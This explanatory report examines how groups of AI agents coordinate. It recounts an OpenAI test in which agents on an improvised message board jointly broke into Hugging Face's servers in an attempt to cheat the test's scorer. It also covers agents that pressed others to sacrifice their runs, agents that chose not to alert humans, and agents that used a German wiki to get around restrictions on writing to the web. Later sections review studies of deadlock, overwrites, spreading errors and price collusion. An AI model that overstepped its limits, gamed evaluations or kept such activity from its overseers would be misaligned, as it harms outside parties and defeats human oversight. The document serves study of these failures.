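The conditions were also unusual. The other 95% or so of the attacking agents ran on an internal model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and the test ran with reduced safeguards. OpenAI later found that its agents' tendency to break into infrastructure during this test could fall more than a hundredfold when they had ChatGPT's usual instructions and harness. The incident is good evidence of what a large group of agents can do, but not of how often an ordinary firm's agents would do it.

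### A false belief that the whole board shared

The main board began on the evening of 8 July, when one agent asked for help with a task it had concluded was impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Other agents had opened a different board about five hours earlier, but most activity moved to the main board.

The founder was probably right about its task. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

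Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything, and they could have submitted it. But some had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. The published version of the test does look for this, but OpenAI's version did not. Wijk and colleagues estimate that attempts to fool this imagined scorer accounted for most of the board's activity from the evening of 9 July until the attack began.

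The attack grew out of the same search. The researchers had their analysis agents examine 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and 97 of them showed interest in reaching the scorer or learning about it. According to OpenAI, some agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag, and this did not improve their scores.

More discussion was unlikely to correct the mistake. The agents relied on the same paper, and most were copies of one model, so their agreement added little evidence. New agents then read about the strict scorer on the board as if it were established fact. An agent's run normally ended when it submitted an answer, so it couldn't tell the others that the flag alone had been enough. OpenAI could have corrected the belief in one sentence but didn't know the agents were discussing it.

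### How the attack became a common project

On 11 July, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90%. The trigger was a message reporting that one agent had obtained data from Hugging Face's servers and that another had repeated the result. Hundreds of agents then left other projects to join.

The attack was a collective decision in the sense used here, since the agents treated it as a common project, took up separate parts of it, and would probably have done something else if nobody had posted the first result. They held no vote, and only 25 of the 100 agents in the sample gave a direct assignment or the division of labour as a reason for joining. We cannot give an exact time for the decision because agents joined in waves between early morning and midday.

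Conformity may have contributed. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "peers doing it. We should continue." However, the message that drew the agents in also contained useful news, and copies of one model with the same problem might each have responded to that news in the same way. The two influences are hard to separate because nobody has rerun the episode with agents that received the news without seeing what their peers were doing.

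### How some agents came to direct others

About ten hours after the board opened, a new agent with the same task and a much larger remaining compute budget introduced itself to the founder. The founder reasoned that the new agent could take over its research and posted a file of notes for it. The new agent then became the board's main coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to named agents.

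Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share was closer to 20% on 9 July and had dropped to about 5% by 11 July. These figures are uncertain because the researchers used different methods to count its assignments and everyone else's. It also had indirect influence, since agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to it.

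The coordinator assigned work as well as announcing what others were already doing. One line of experiments had largely stopped on 9 July. The coordinator appointed new agents to continue it and told them to recruit volunteers, and on 11 July one of those volunteers obtained a useful result.

The coordinator had the founder's notes, a large budget and a plan at a time when many agents were looking for something to try. No agent had elected it, and it could not force the others to obey. When the attack began, other agents took the lead. One of them, which had made the most important technical advance that afternoon, was soon assigning agents to separate "lanes" of the work. An operator trying to intervene would have had to follow these changes in leadership from the messages, because there was no permanent orchestrator to instruct.

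### Owners, holds and vetoes

The agents developed a small vocabulary for managing the files and tools they shared. We can infer what the main terms meant from how the agents used them:

- An *owner* was responsible for a file or project, and others were expected to leave changes to it.
- *HOLD* asked others to wait, or announced that the sender would itself refrain from acting.
- *VETO* blocked an action that another agent had proposed.
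- *STOP* told agents to end something already under way.
- *GO* gave permission to proceed.

The researchers' software classified 3,810 messages from the period as coordination, about 6% of all messages that weren't files. No program enforced these rules, so they worked only when agents read them and chose to comply.

Agents sometimes deferred to one another. When one of the attack's coordinators asked the "swarm" to hold while it prepared its next step, agents reasoned that they should wait for its GO. Another agent wanted to email a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, and asked the board to consent or veto. A second agent vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea. Wijk and colleagues think the agent that objected probably took part in the attack itself, which continued without the email.

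Other holds failed. One agent noticed that many others were violating a HOLD and decided to keep complying with it. Another discovered that someone had changed a shared repository despite a HOLD, which meant that a job the agent had planned might run the wrong program. OpenAI quoted a message in which an agent complained that another's activity was blocking a shared queue and that its requests to pause had gone unanswered.

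The rules could also make agents bolder. One agent that had gained access to a cloud service reasoned that it was free to explore because the board had issued no HOLD. Another had paused because it thought running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. When a different agent posted GO with a six-minute deadline, the paused agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although the sender had no more right than it did to permit the action.

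### Two decisions made by silence

Agents sometimes announced what they were about to do and went ahead if nobody objected. Wijk and colleagues describe one case where this worked fairly well and one where the other agents had almost no chance to respond.

In the first, a team had placed a file in shared storage and agreed that only its owner, agent B, could write there. The file disappeared, and this is how agent D replaced it:

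1. D found that B was not responding and considered contacting two other members of the team.
2. D had its own copy of the file. It tested the copy while it waited, so that it would be ready if needed.
3. It weighed breaking the one-writer rule against leaving the file missing. Some of the team had wanted to wait, but D judged that the consensus was to proceed.
4. It looked for a precedent and found that another agent had once waited for a time before making a similar emergency replacement.
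5. It announced a countdown to the whole board.
6. Nobody vetoed the plan, so D uploaded its copy.
7. B came back, thanked D for taking over, and said that it would hold its own writes and monitor the result.

In the second case, an agent posted a proposal with higher stakes and said it would proceed unless another agent vetoed it within about 40 seconds. Nobody answered, and the agent went ahead. The investigators could not determine exactly what it did.

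Both agents took silence as permission, but the silence was much better evidence in the first case. D's team had already discussed the matter, the replacement matched something the team had approved before, and D had checked that its copy worked. In the second case, agents that were busy with a long command or reading another part of the board could easily have missed the whole objection window, so we can't infer that they agreed or even knew about the proposal.

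B accepted the takeover, which left the group with one current version of the file and one agent responsible for writing it. If B had returned and uploaded its own version without reading the board, B and D might have kept overwriting each other's versions. The countdown was useful partly because it left B a record of what D had done and why.

These are two anecdotes, and nobody has counted how often announced deadlines worked on the board. The first decision followed a good procedure, but that did not make it a good decision, because the file was part of the effort to cheat on the test.

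### Signing messages after an impersonation

Anyone could post on the board under any name. On the morning of 13 July, one agent admitted that it had confused two names, posted as another agent and accidentally triggered an action. Soon afterwards, an agent that coordinated much of that day's work announced that future GO messages would need a signature.

Under the scheme, an agent published one of two linked keys under its name and kept the other secret. It signed messages with the secret key, and anyone could check the signatures with the published one. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. The transcripts show several agents checking signatures before acting, though at least one seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

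Signatures made it harder to forge an instruction from an agent with a known key, but they proved only that the sender held that key. Any agent could have been the first to claim a name, and a valid signature on a GO did not show that the sender was entitled to approve the action or that the action was permitted.

### Agents that accepted losses, and agents that refused

Some of the group's experiments could end a participating agent's run or make its task impossible. The main coordinator often assigned a "recruiter" to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to take part. One agent got permission for such a test on the condition that it accept "permadeath", and it went ahead.

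Recruiters sometimes pressed agents that hesitated. One agent promised to take part, then tried to delay by two hours. Another told it to keep its promise because the result could "save hundreds". The reluctant agent eventually concluded that it should comply, although the investigators couldn't confirm that it did. A different agent still had a very large budget and worried about giving up its own chance of success. After others urged it to proceed, it decided that the sacrifice was rational because its own chances might already be close to zero.

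That calculation depended on the mistake about the scorer. Agents called themselves "poisoned" once they had seen the flag by illegitimate means, because they expected the scorer to find this in their transcripts. Recruiters told them they had nothing to lose. In fact, a poisoned agent could have passed by submitting the flag. These agents' willingness to help others was real in that it changed what they did, but they were badly wrong about what they stood to lose by helping.

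A failed experiment could lead the group to change course. On 9 July, an agent volunteered for a test that might crash its run and never reported back. Within about ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test, and the group became much more cautious about similar ones. The agents had in effect withdrawn their approval of the experiment, but they couldn't restore the lost agent by doing so.

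A few agents refused to join the attack. One stayed away after concluding that others were acting maliciously. OpenAI quotes two more that declined to take part, describing what was happening as clearly unethical or as infrastructure hacking. Another agent abandoned a risky experiment of its own minutes before submitting its answer, because it thought the likely benefit to the group was too small.

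Agents that refused usually limited only their own actions. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human or reporting the behaviour outside the group, but none did. Some thought reporting was not their task or saw no easy way to do it, and others took their concerns to the message board instead.

### How the attack ended

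At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time. By early that morning, all 11 agents the analysis identified as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped. The investigators don't know why, but they suspect that an outside process ended the runs. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, so it can't have stopped them in response to the attack.

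Activity on the board fell sharply. On 13 July, Hugging Face locked out the agents that remained. Some thought the service might be temporarily overloaded and decided to wait. One posted on the board that a credential was no longer valid and that this line of work was dead.

The board survived, and after 13 July a later set of agents discovered it and took up signing messages, although the agents that had introduced signing had mostly gone quiet. Activity against OpenAI's own systems continued until a security alert on 19 July led the company to investigate. OpenAI then stopped the test and, early on 20 July, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. It shut down the family of internal models between 23 and 29 July.

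### The board that came back

OpenAI had already erased an earlier message board on its server without recognising its importance. In May, an agent in training had left a note there asking other agents for a missing file, and others found similar notes the next day. Agents were still exchanging messages this way in late June, and by 4 July they were using the server so heavily that it failed.

OpenAI's security team took the server offline, removed credentials, blocked a known weakness and installed a fresh copy, which also deleted all the messages. On-call staff had noticed the improvised board in June, but OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage did not recognise its significance. The test resumed on 7 July, and agents were communicating through the new server by 17:00 UTC the next day, about 20 hours after the investigators' first transcript begins.

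The published accounts give slightly different dates for these events, partly because they cover different periods. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives 7 to 13 July as the scope of the outside investigation. Wijk and colleagues state that it ran from 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later. The dates fit together as follows:

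| Date | Event | How the accounts differ |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | An agent leaves a note, and others find similar notes | Only OpenAI's accounts cover this period in detail |
| 4–6 July | The server fails, and OpenAI replaces it and erases the board | Wijk and colleagues date the replacement to 6 July; OpenAI's online timeline lists the rebuilt server under 8 July, apparently as work already finished |
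| 7 July | The test resumes | Wijk and colleagues' summary gives 8 July, but their detailed chronology and OpenAI's technical report give 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents open new boards | The accounts agree |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | The accounts agree, though agents had obtained login details on 10 July |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects the activity and disables the message repositories | This falls outside Wijk and colleagues' period |

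The agents could start messaging each other again without the old messages. The founder of the main board noticed that others were using the same server, realised that folder names could carry messages, and asked for help. It didn't know that agents had opened another board earlier that day. Agents also seem to have invented personal mailboxes twice, independently, about five hours apart. OpenAI notes that the internal model had been in training while the first board existed, so it may have learned to look for such channels.

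The kettle firm's log would have preserved its decision through a restart. Here OpenAI deleted the board, along with the plans and discoveries the agents had shared on it, but new agents recreated the practice behind it. They had the same model and many of the same impossible tasks, which gave them the same reasons to communicate, and the server could still carry their messages.

### Messages on a German wiki

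A separate case came to light on collusion.wiki, a site that documents about 18,000 posts by AI agents, mostly on an almost disused German-language wiki. The agents appear to have been given timed questions to answer by searching the web. They could read websites but were not supposed to write to them. Many had questions that other agents had already answered, so they used the wiki to share answers, useful links and ways around their restrictions.

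The agents began by posting links on 24 May. On 16 June they started to coordinate on a large scale and made about 13,000 edits over the next seven days. One agent noticed that the site's administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so it made a backup page whose name began with ZZZ. The activity stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from edits on 1 and 2 July.

The investigators believe that the agents belonged to OpenAI but were different from those that attacked Hugging Face. Many identified themselves as OpenAI's, and almost all of the edits came from addresses on Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses. Visitors from OpenAI's network began viewing the pages on 21 June, a day before the posts stopped, which suggests that the company intervened. This evidence is strong but circumstantial.

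We can learn less about collective decisions from the wiki than from the July transcripts. The wiki contains the agents' posts but not their reasoning, so we can't tell why an agent followed a suggestion or whether it considered a question settled. The agents used more than 3,700 names, which they chose themselves, and one agent could have used several. They clearly pooled information, but an agent that copied an answer from a page did not necessarily join a group decision. Their clearest shared choice was to keep using the same wiki.

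## How coordination between agents breaks down

A group of agents can fail even when every member does its own job properly. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that a group of safe agents is not necessarily safe. These failures often come from what one agent passes to another, or from the order in which the agents act.

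### What failed runs contain

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) drew up a list of failures that many later studies build on. They ran seven popular multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks and kept traces of the agents' messages and actions. Six expert annotators, starting without a fixed list, described what had gone wrong in the traces and grouped similar problems. Annotators then labelled the same traces independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions until they agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

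They ended up with 14 kinds of failure in three categories:

| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and design | About 44% | An agent repeats a finished step, ignores a requirement or doesn't recognise when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | About 32% | An agent withholds information, guesses instead of asking, or acts against its own stated reasoning |
| Verification | About 24% | The agents finish too early, or check the result badly or not at all |

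The two most common failures were repeating a finished step, at about 16%, and acting against stated reasoning, at about 13%. An agent working alone can do both. These percentages are shares of the recorded failures, so they don't show how often teams fail.

The models in those traces are now old. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, used related categories with stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They put coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicts over who does what, at 1.8% in teams with an orchestrator, 3.2% in teams of equals, and 12.4% in teams that combined both arrangements. They attribute the 12.4% figure to the complexity of the protocol. The two studies counted different things, so the lower figures can't be used to measure how much models have improved.

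*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) extends the list to agents that act for different people or firms. Losing the conversation's history, restarting the conversation and repeating a step are three of the 14 failures, and they do not arise when each agent holds its own context. Other failures appear only when agents have separate employers or private information. Whether something counts as a failure can also depend on whose side we take. If Supplier B's sales agent keeps its lowest acceptable price secret, it withholds information from the kettle firm but serves Supplier B well.

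### Lost information and repeated work

Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent accurately but leaves out the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, which is usually right. It therefore buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport, even though neither agent has disobeyed an instruction.

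A form with required fields would have prevented this, because the booking agent would have noticed that the airport was missing and asked for it. Reid and colleagues recommend such forms for handovers in general and cite engineers at GitHub who blamed unreliable handovers on "missing structure, not model capability". But like a certificate check on new suppliers, a form only protects against the omissions its designer thought of.

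Agents repeat each other's work when they don't know what the others have started, or when an orchestrator splits a job that doesn't divide well. Kim and colleagues found the second problem in a test based on the game Minecraft. An agent working alone looked up a recipe, arranged the materials and crafted the item. In a team, one agent researched the recipe, another checked an inventory that they could all already see, and a third did the crafting.

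How much work teams duplicate is less clear. Kim and colleagues give redundancy scores of 0.41 to 0.50 for different kinds of team, but they define the score both as the share of subtasks that several agents performed and as the similarity of the agents' outputs. Agents that research different parts of one subject could produce similar text without duplicating any work, so these scores don't show that teams did nearly half their work twice.

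### Two agents and one record

Suppose the kettle firm's stock record shows 900 kettles. Two agents read it at the same time, one to subtract 130 sales and the other to add a delivery of 400. The first writes 770 and the second writes 1,300. The correct figure is 1,170, but whichever agent writes last erases the other's change. In a small test in *S-Bus* (2026), four agents wrote to the same entry at once and silently overwrote each other's work in all 20 trials.

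*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) treats a write as conflicting if another agent has changed the file since the writer last read it. If the stock record carries a version number, a program can detect this conflict, refuse the second write and make that agent read the record again.

Checking the file that an agent writes to isn't always enough. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, recorded a failure in which the two agents never wrote to the same thing. One agent had to repair every service that was running a faulty version of some software. The other had to create a test copy of one of those services. The events happened in this order:

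1. The repair agent listed the affected services. The test copy did not exist yet.
2. The copying agent read which version the original service was using, and found the faulty one.
3. It created the copy with that version.
4. The repair agent fixed the services on its list, including the original.

Both agents reported success, but the copy still had the faulty software and was due to receive some user traffic at the next release. If either agent had finished before the other began, the copy would have had the correct version. Many systems give each agent its own files to change to prevent collisions, but these agents already had separate things to change, and the fault came from what they had read.

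Lyu and colleagues tested ten workloads in which agents needed the same data. Without coordination, only 13% of trials passed. The researchers chose workloads that cause collisions, so a typical fleet should do better. The usual methods of preventing or handling conflicts also worked poorly. When agents locked everything they used until they had finished, they were only 1.04 times as fast as agents working one after another. When they worked freely and started again after a conflict, they were slower than with locking and used 1.83 times as many tokens. The researchers' own system notifies an agent when something it has read changes, and the agent repairs only the steps that depended on it. This was 1.4 times as fast as working one after another, with correctness within 5%.

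### Agents that wait for each other

In a deadlock, each agent holds something another needs while waiting for something another holds. The kettle firm's buying agent might lock the supplier record and wait for the budget, while the payments agent has locked the budget and is waiting for the supplier record. Both would wait forever. In Lyu and colleagues' locking tests, deadlocks occurred 0.81 times per trial, partly because language models take minutes to do work that an ordinary database finishes in milliseconds.

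The standard puzzle about deadlock has five philosophers at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. A philosopher needs two forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, nobody can pick up a second. *DPBench* (2026) gave language models this puzzle. When five agents acted at once without exchanging messages, they deadlocked in 25% of runs with GPT-5.2 and 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, with three other models in between. When the agents took turns, four of the six models tested had no deadlocks.

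One round of messages just before acting did not reliably help Gemini agents, which still deadlocked in 86.7% of runs. Several rounds, different instructions or a different group size could bring the deadlock rate close to zero, so the failure depends heavily on these conditions.

Training can also fail to fix the problem. In *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026), Qwen3-14B deadlocked in 87% to 90% of episodes both before and after reinforcement learning. Agents could earn a high reward in episodes where none of them ate, so a rising training score would not have been evidence of better coordination.

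A fixed order solves the puzzle without negotiation. If the forks are numbered and every philosopher picks up the lower-numbered one first, two neighbours reach for the same fork at the start, so the philosophers can't all end up waiting for one another in a circle. The kettle firm's software could likewise require every agent to lock the budget before the supplier record.

### Early errors and shared flaws

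An error made early in a chain of agents becomes an input for every later agent. Reid and colleagues describe a study by Barrak of three agents that planned a task, carried it out and criticised the result. A flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) models how such errors spread. The researchers planted an error in the first agent's instructions and measured the share of agents that adopted it after each message. In chains, the share rose step by step. In networks with more links, an agent can receive the same error from several others, which makes it more likely to adopt it. In a simple version of the model, where each of k neighbours passes on the error with probability q, the agent adopts it with probability

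P = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

If q is 0.3, the probability is 30% with one neighbour and 66% with three, even if all three got the error from the same source.

A shared file can spread an error between agents without any messages. AI Village is a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Reid and colleagues report that the four agents each spent more than eight hours over four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. Running on different models did not protect the agents from the error.

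A flaw in a shared model can cause many errors at once even if the agents never communicate. Suppose the kettle firm's 50 branch agents each have a 1% chance of misreading the date on a supplier's offer. If their mistakes are independent, there is on average about one misreading for every two offers, and the other branches carry on normally. If the mistake comes from the way their common model reads one date format, all 50 are usually right, but on one offer in 100 they all order for the wrong month. Both cases average half a mistake per offer, so the firm can't tell them apart by the average error rate and needs to check whether the mistakes occur together.

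### Groups that overcorrect

Agents can also disrupt a group's coordination by all reacting to the same information. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) studies this with a game called Group Binary Search. Each player picks a number, and the group has 15 rounds to make the numbers add up to a hidden target. Players can't communicate or see each other's choices. After each round, they all learn either whether the sum was too high or too low, or exactly how far off it was.

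Suppose the target is 60 and three players each choose 10. The sum is 30 too low. If every player adds 30, the new sum is 120, which is 60 too high. If every player then subtracts 60, it is 120 too low. In general, if each of n players corrects a fraction a of an error e, the next error is

(1 − na)e.

When each of n players corrects a fraction a of the group's error, the error shrinks only if a is between 0 and 2/n, and it disappears in one step if a is 1/n. A group of 17 in which everyone corrects more than about 12% of the error will move further from the target each time. Players can avoid this by making small changes, or by having only a few of them adjust while the rest keep their numbers.

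The researchers ran 18 sessions of ten games with groups of 2 to 17 agents, using the same group sizes and targets as a 2011 experiment with people. DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus was among the best of the four models. The table shows the average number of rounds it needed, counting an unsolved game as 15 rounds.

| Group size | People, told the exact error | DeepSeek, told the exact error | People, told only the direction | DeepSeek, told only the direction |
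|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 4.34 | 5.02 | 9.29 | 6.65 |
| 4–7 | 8.72 | 8.40 | 10.84 | 10.48 |
| 10–17 | 11.05 | 12.00 | 12.85 | 12.60 |

This model was therefore about as good as people, and better when the feedback gave only the direction of the error. Other models did much worse. Groups of four or more agents running on Llama 3.3 without step-by-step reasoning hit the 15-round limit in every game where the feedback gave the exact error. People also improved over successive games, while the models mostly didn't.

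The models differed from people most clearly in how often they changed their numbers. In many groups of models, nearly every agent switched at the start, and switching was still heavy near the end, when people had mostly settled down. In the largest human groups, 19% of players kept one number for a whole game when they knew the exact error, but no model ever did. On average, groups of people corrected about 77% of the error each round, leaving 23%, while groups of models corrected about 139%, overshooting by 39%. Both would still converge, but the game requires an exact hit, and constant switching makes that harder.

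Advising the agents to take on steady roles had no consistent effect, and mixing models didn't help. But Maini and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-14B model by rewarding it for keeping its number, which raised the rate at which it did so from near 0 to near 100%. Groups often did best at a rate between these extremes, because a group in which no agent changes its number can't correct errors.

The tested models are all old now, and deployed agents can usually message each other. But branch agents that share only a total could still fail in the same way. If the kettle firm announced that it was 300 kettles short and each of 50 branch agents ordered 300, it would receive 15,000.

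### When a team does worse than one agent

Kim and colleagues compared a single-agent design with four team designs on six tests. They used nine models and gave every design the same instructions, tools and total computing budget. In the independent design, agents worked alone and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In the central design, an orchestrator assigned and checked the work. In the peer design, agents debated as equals in rounds. The hybrid design kept the orchestrator but also allowed some contact between workers.

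The results below are average percentages of tasks solved.

| Test | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 (central) | About 55 (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8 | 34.7 (peer) | About 21 (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | 66.4 (peer) | About 56 (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | 35.0 (independent) | 27.8 (central) |
| Software repairs | 52.2 | 51.1 (hybrid) | 44.4 (independent) |
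| Minecraft crafting | 56.8 | 34.6 (hybrid) | 17.0 (independent) |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents because one can read company filings while another follows the news and a third studies operations. In crafting, each step depends on the one before, so a team uses much of its budget on messages about work that one agent could do alone.

Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents tend to lower performance once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. Their results on software repairs and crafting fit this threshold, but on office tasks a team of equals beat a single agent that solved 62.9%. The statistical term behind the threshold was also no longer significant when the researchers accounted for correlation between results from the same test. An operator can treat the 45% figure as a reason to test a single agent first, but not as a firm limit.

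The study reports "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for peer teams, 5.1 for hybrids and 4.4 for central teams. These figures are estimates, based on the tokens in the traces, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. They don't mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Based on average success rates, independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. The ratio of central teams' failures to single agents' was 1.01. The amplification figures are also hard to interpret because the independent agents never communicated, and the study records no coordination failures among them.

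Checking seemed to reduce information loss. The reported rate of failure to use earlier facts was 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents and 8.3% for teams with an orchestrator. A second agent can notice what the first forgot, although each handover is another chance to lose information.

The equal budgets make the comparison fair but limit how well it applies to large fleets. Trials averaged about 4,800 tokens of reasoning, while many of OpenAI's agents in July produced transcripts of millions of tokens. The teams had at most nine members. An operator who pays for more computation may gain from a team that would lose under a fixed budget, as Anthropic's research system suggests.

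### When good coordination harms others

Agents can also coordinate very well at the expense of people outside the group, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face. Price collusion is a quieter example. Suppose the kettle firm and one rival each leave pricing to an agent, and both pay €18 per kettle. With invented sales figures, their weekly profits might be:

| Prices | Kettle firm's profit | Rival's profit |
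|---|---|---|
| Both charge €45 | €13,500 | €13,500 |
| Kettle firm charges €42, rival €45 | €16,800 | €8,910 |
| Both charge €42 | €12,480 | €12,480 |

In any single week, the kettle firm earns more by charging €42 than €45, whatever its rival does. But if the rival matches the cut a week later, the firm gains €3,300 in the first week and then loses €1,020 every week, compared with staying at €45. By the fourth week of matched prices, these losses exceed the gain. Two agents that watch each other's prices and plan a month ahead could therefore both stay at €45 without exchanging a message. If the two firms sell 1,000 kettles a week between them, their customers pay €3,000 a week more than they would at €42.

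The example shows why collusion can be profitable, but not how often language models collude. Tests for breakdown would miss this collusion because the agents lose no messages, overwrite no records and never deadlock, and both operators see higher profits. Giving the agents a better way to communicate could make the arrangement more stable. To detect it, someone has to measure its effect on outsiders, for example by comparing the agents' prices with those they set when they can't see each other's. The remedy is also different, because the kettle firm can instruct its own agent to price independently but can't control its rival's.

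## Revoking or changing a decision the group has adopted

Suppose the kettle firm's payments agent had discovered on Monday afternoon that Supplier B's kettles had no safety certificate. If it had stopped paying Supplier B without telling the other agents, the buying agent would have kept ordering and the stock agent would have kept preparing for a delivery that nobody was going to pay for. The group would not have revoked the decision, even though one agent had dropped it. To avoid this, a group needs rules for when a member may drop a decision, whom it has to tell, and how the others learn that the decision no longer holds.

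### Whether one member can end a joint decision

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argues in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (2022) that people who act together have a joint commitment. They create it by openly expressing their readiness to be bound together to a goal, and because they created it together, they normally have to rescind it together. In her example, José and Marta are walking to the bank when José announces that he is going home. Marta can fairly object that he should have asked her first.

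Gilbert allows exceptions, such as when the parties agree in advance that one of them may leave. In Gilbert (2009), *Shared intention and personal intentions*, Queenie gets Rom to accept that she can stop whenever she likes before they set out for the shops. Someone who becomes unable to continue can simply say so. A member can be justified in not doing their part, for example because the goal is immoral, but this does not end the commitment. *The Impersistence of Joint Commitments* adds that unexpected events can dissolve a commitment.

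Michael Bratman, in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, describes a looser arrangement. People share an intention when each intends that they act together, intends that their plans fit together, and will normally keep the intention only as long as the others do, and when all of this is largely out in the open. These are personal intentions, so any member can change their own and leave. Members often have obligations to one another, but these come from promises or from encouraging others to rely on them. A string quartet whose members all insist on "no obligations" can still play well. Bratman (2008) accepts that the others might justifiably be surprised if one member left without warning.

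Gilbert objects that groups based on Bratman's interlocking intentions are unstable. She imagines a customer who wants to buy human-like creatures that can carry a table together or play quartets. One company's creatures have interlocking intentions, and the customer worries that any of them could quit whenever it felt like it. The customer instead buys from the other company, whose creatures understand that they can't end a joint commitment alone and that they owe it to each other to continue.

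Bratman's reply, *Two Faces of Our Idea of Acting Together*, separates what people owe each other from what explains their behaviour. If José and Marta agree to walk to the bank but each secretly intends to stop halfway, they may have obligations to each other, yet their intentions will lead them to abandon the walk.

An operator is in much the same position as Gilbert's customer, but it must also plan for the shared goal being a mistake. If every agent had to consent before the kettle firm's group could drop Supplier B, a single agent that had not understood the problem could keep the decision in force. Under Gilbert's first exception, the operator can avoid this by specifying in advance who may end a decision alone. Bratman's reply is also a useful warning, since an agreement in a log doesn't show that the agents will act on it. Neither philosopher's argument settles whether AI agents can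 owe each other anything, but an operator can write rules for ending decisions without knowing the answer.

### The duty to tell the others

Computer scientists turned these ideas into rules that software could follow. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) formally defined joint commitment, and *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) developed the definition further. The definition begins with a single agent's persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal if it believes the goal has not yet been achieved, wants it to be achieved, and will keep wanting this until it comes to believe that the goal has been achieved, that it never will be, or that the reason for pursuing it no longer applies.

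In a team, an agent that reaches one of these conclusions may stop pursuing the goal, but it then acquires a new one, which is to make sure that all the others know. A team has a joint persistent goal if its members:

- mutually believe that the goal has not been achieved;
- mutually believe that they all want it to be achieved;
- continue to mutually believe that each of them is either pursuing the goal or trying to tell the others why it should end, until they all mutually believe that it should.

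The payments agent could therefore stop paying as soon as it learned about the certificate, but it would have to tell the other four agents. Until they heard from it, they could assume it was either doing its part or trying to reach them. Levesque and colleagues regard these predictions about what team members need to communicate as an important result of the theory.

The definition makes it important to record why the group adopted a decision. Suppose Supplier C offers the same kettle for €17. If the agents chose Supplier B to save at least a tenth of the old cost, that reason still applies and they should keep their decision. If they chose it to use the cheapest supplier, that reason no longer applies and they may drop the decision.

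Mutual belief is also hard to achieve. It requires every agent to believe something, to believe that the others believe it, and so on without end. Agents can't reach this state if messages may be lost or take an uncertain time to arrive. An operator can settle for a weaker guarantee by having every affected agent acknowledge the withdrawal and by following up with those that don't reply. Tambe (1996) warns that an unexpected break in communication often disrupts teams that rely on detailed plans made in advance.

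### Rules for reconsidering a decision

Jennings, in *Commitments and conventions* (1993), criticised this definition for combining a commitment with one fixed rule for dropping it. He separated the two, defining a commitment as a pledge to do something and a convention as a rule for when to reconsider the pledge and what to do then. An operator can therefore change the convention to suit the situation.

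One of Jennings's conventions is for networks with limited capacity. An agent that drops a commitment because it has become impossible or pointless must tell every agent whose work depends on that commitment. If the network isn't overloaded, it also tells agents that would have found the work useful but don't depend on it. Jennings sets a stricter minimum for joint commitments. An agent must tell the whole team if its commitment to the goal or to the team changes, and it must check whether the joint effort is still viable when another member's commitment changes.

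A more detailed convention, called joint responsibility, distinguishes the goal from the plan for reaching it. The agents drop the plan if it won't produce the desired result, if they can't carry it out, or if someone has carried it out incorrectly. They then look for a new plan, first with the same team and then, if that fails, with a different one, and give up the goal only if they can't find any plan. At the kettle firm, the missing certificate would make the agents drop the plan to use Supplier B, but they would keep the goal of cutting costs by a tenth and could look for another cheap supplier.

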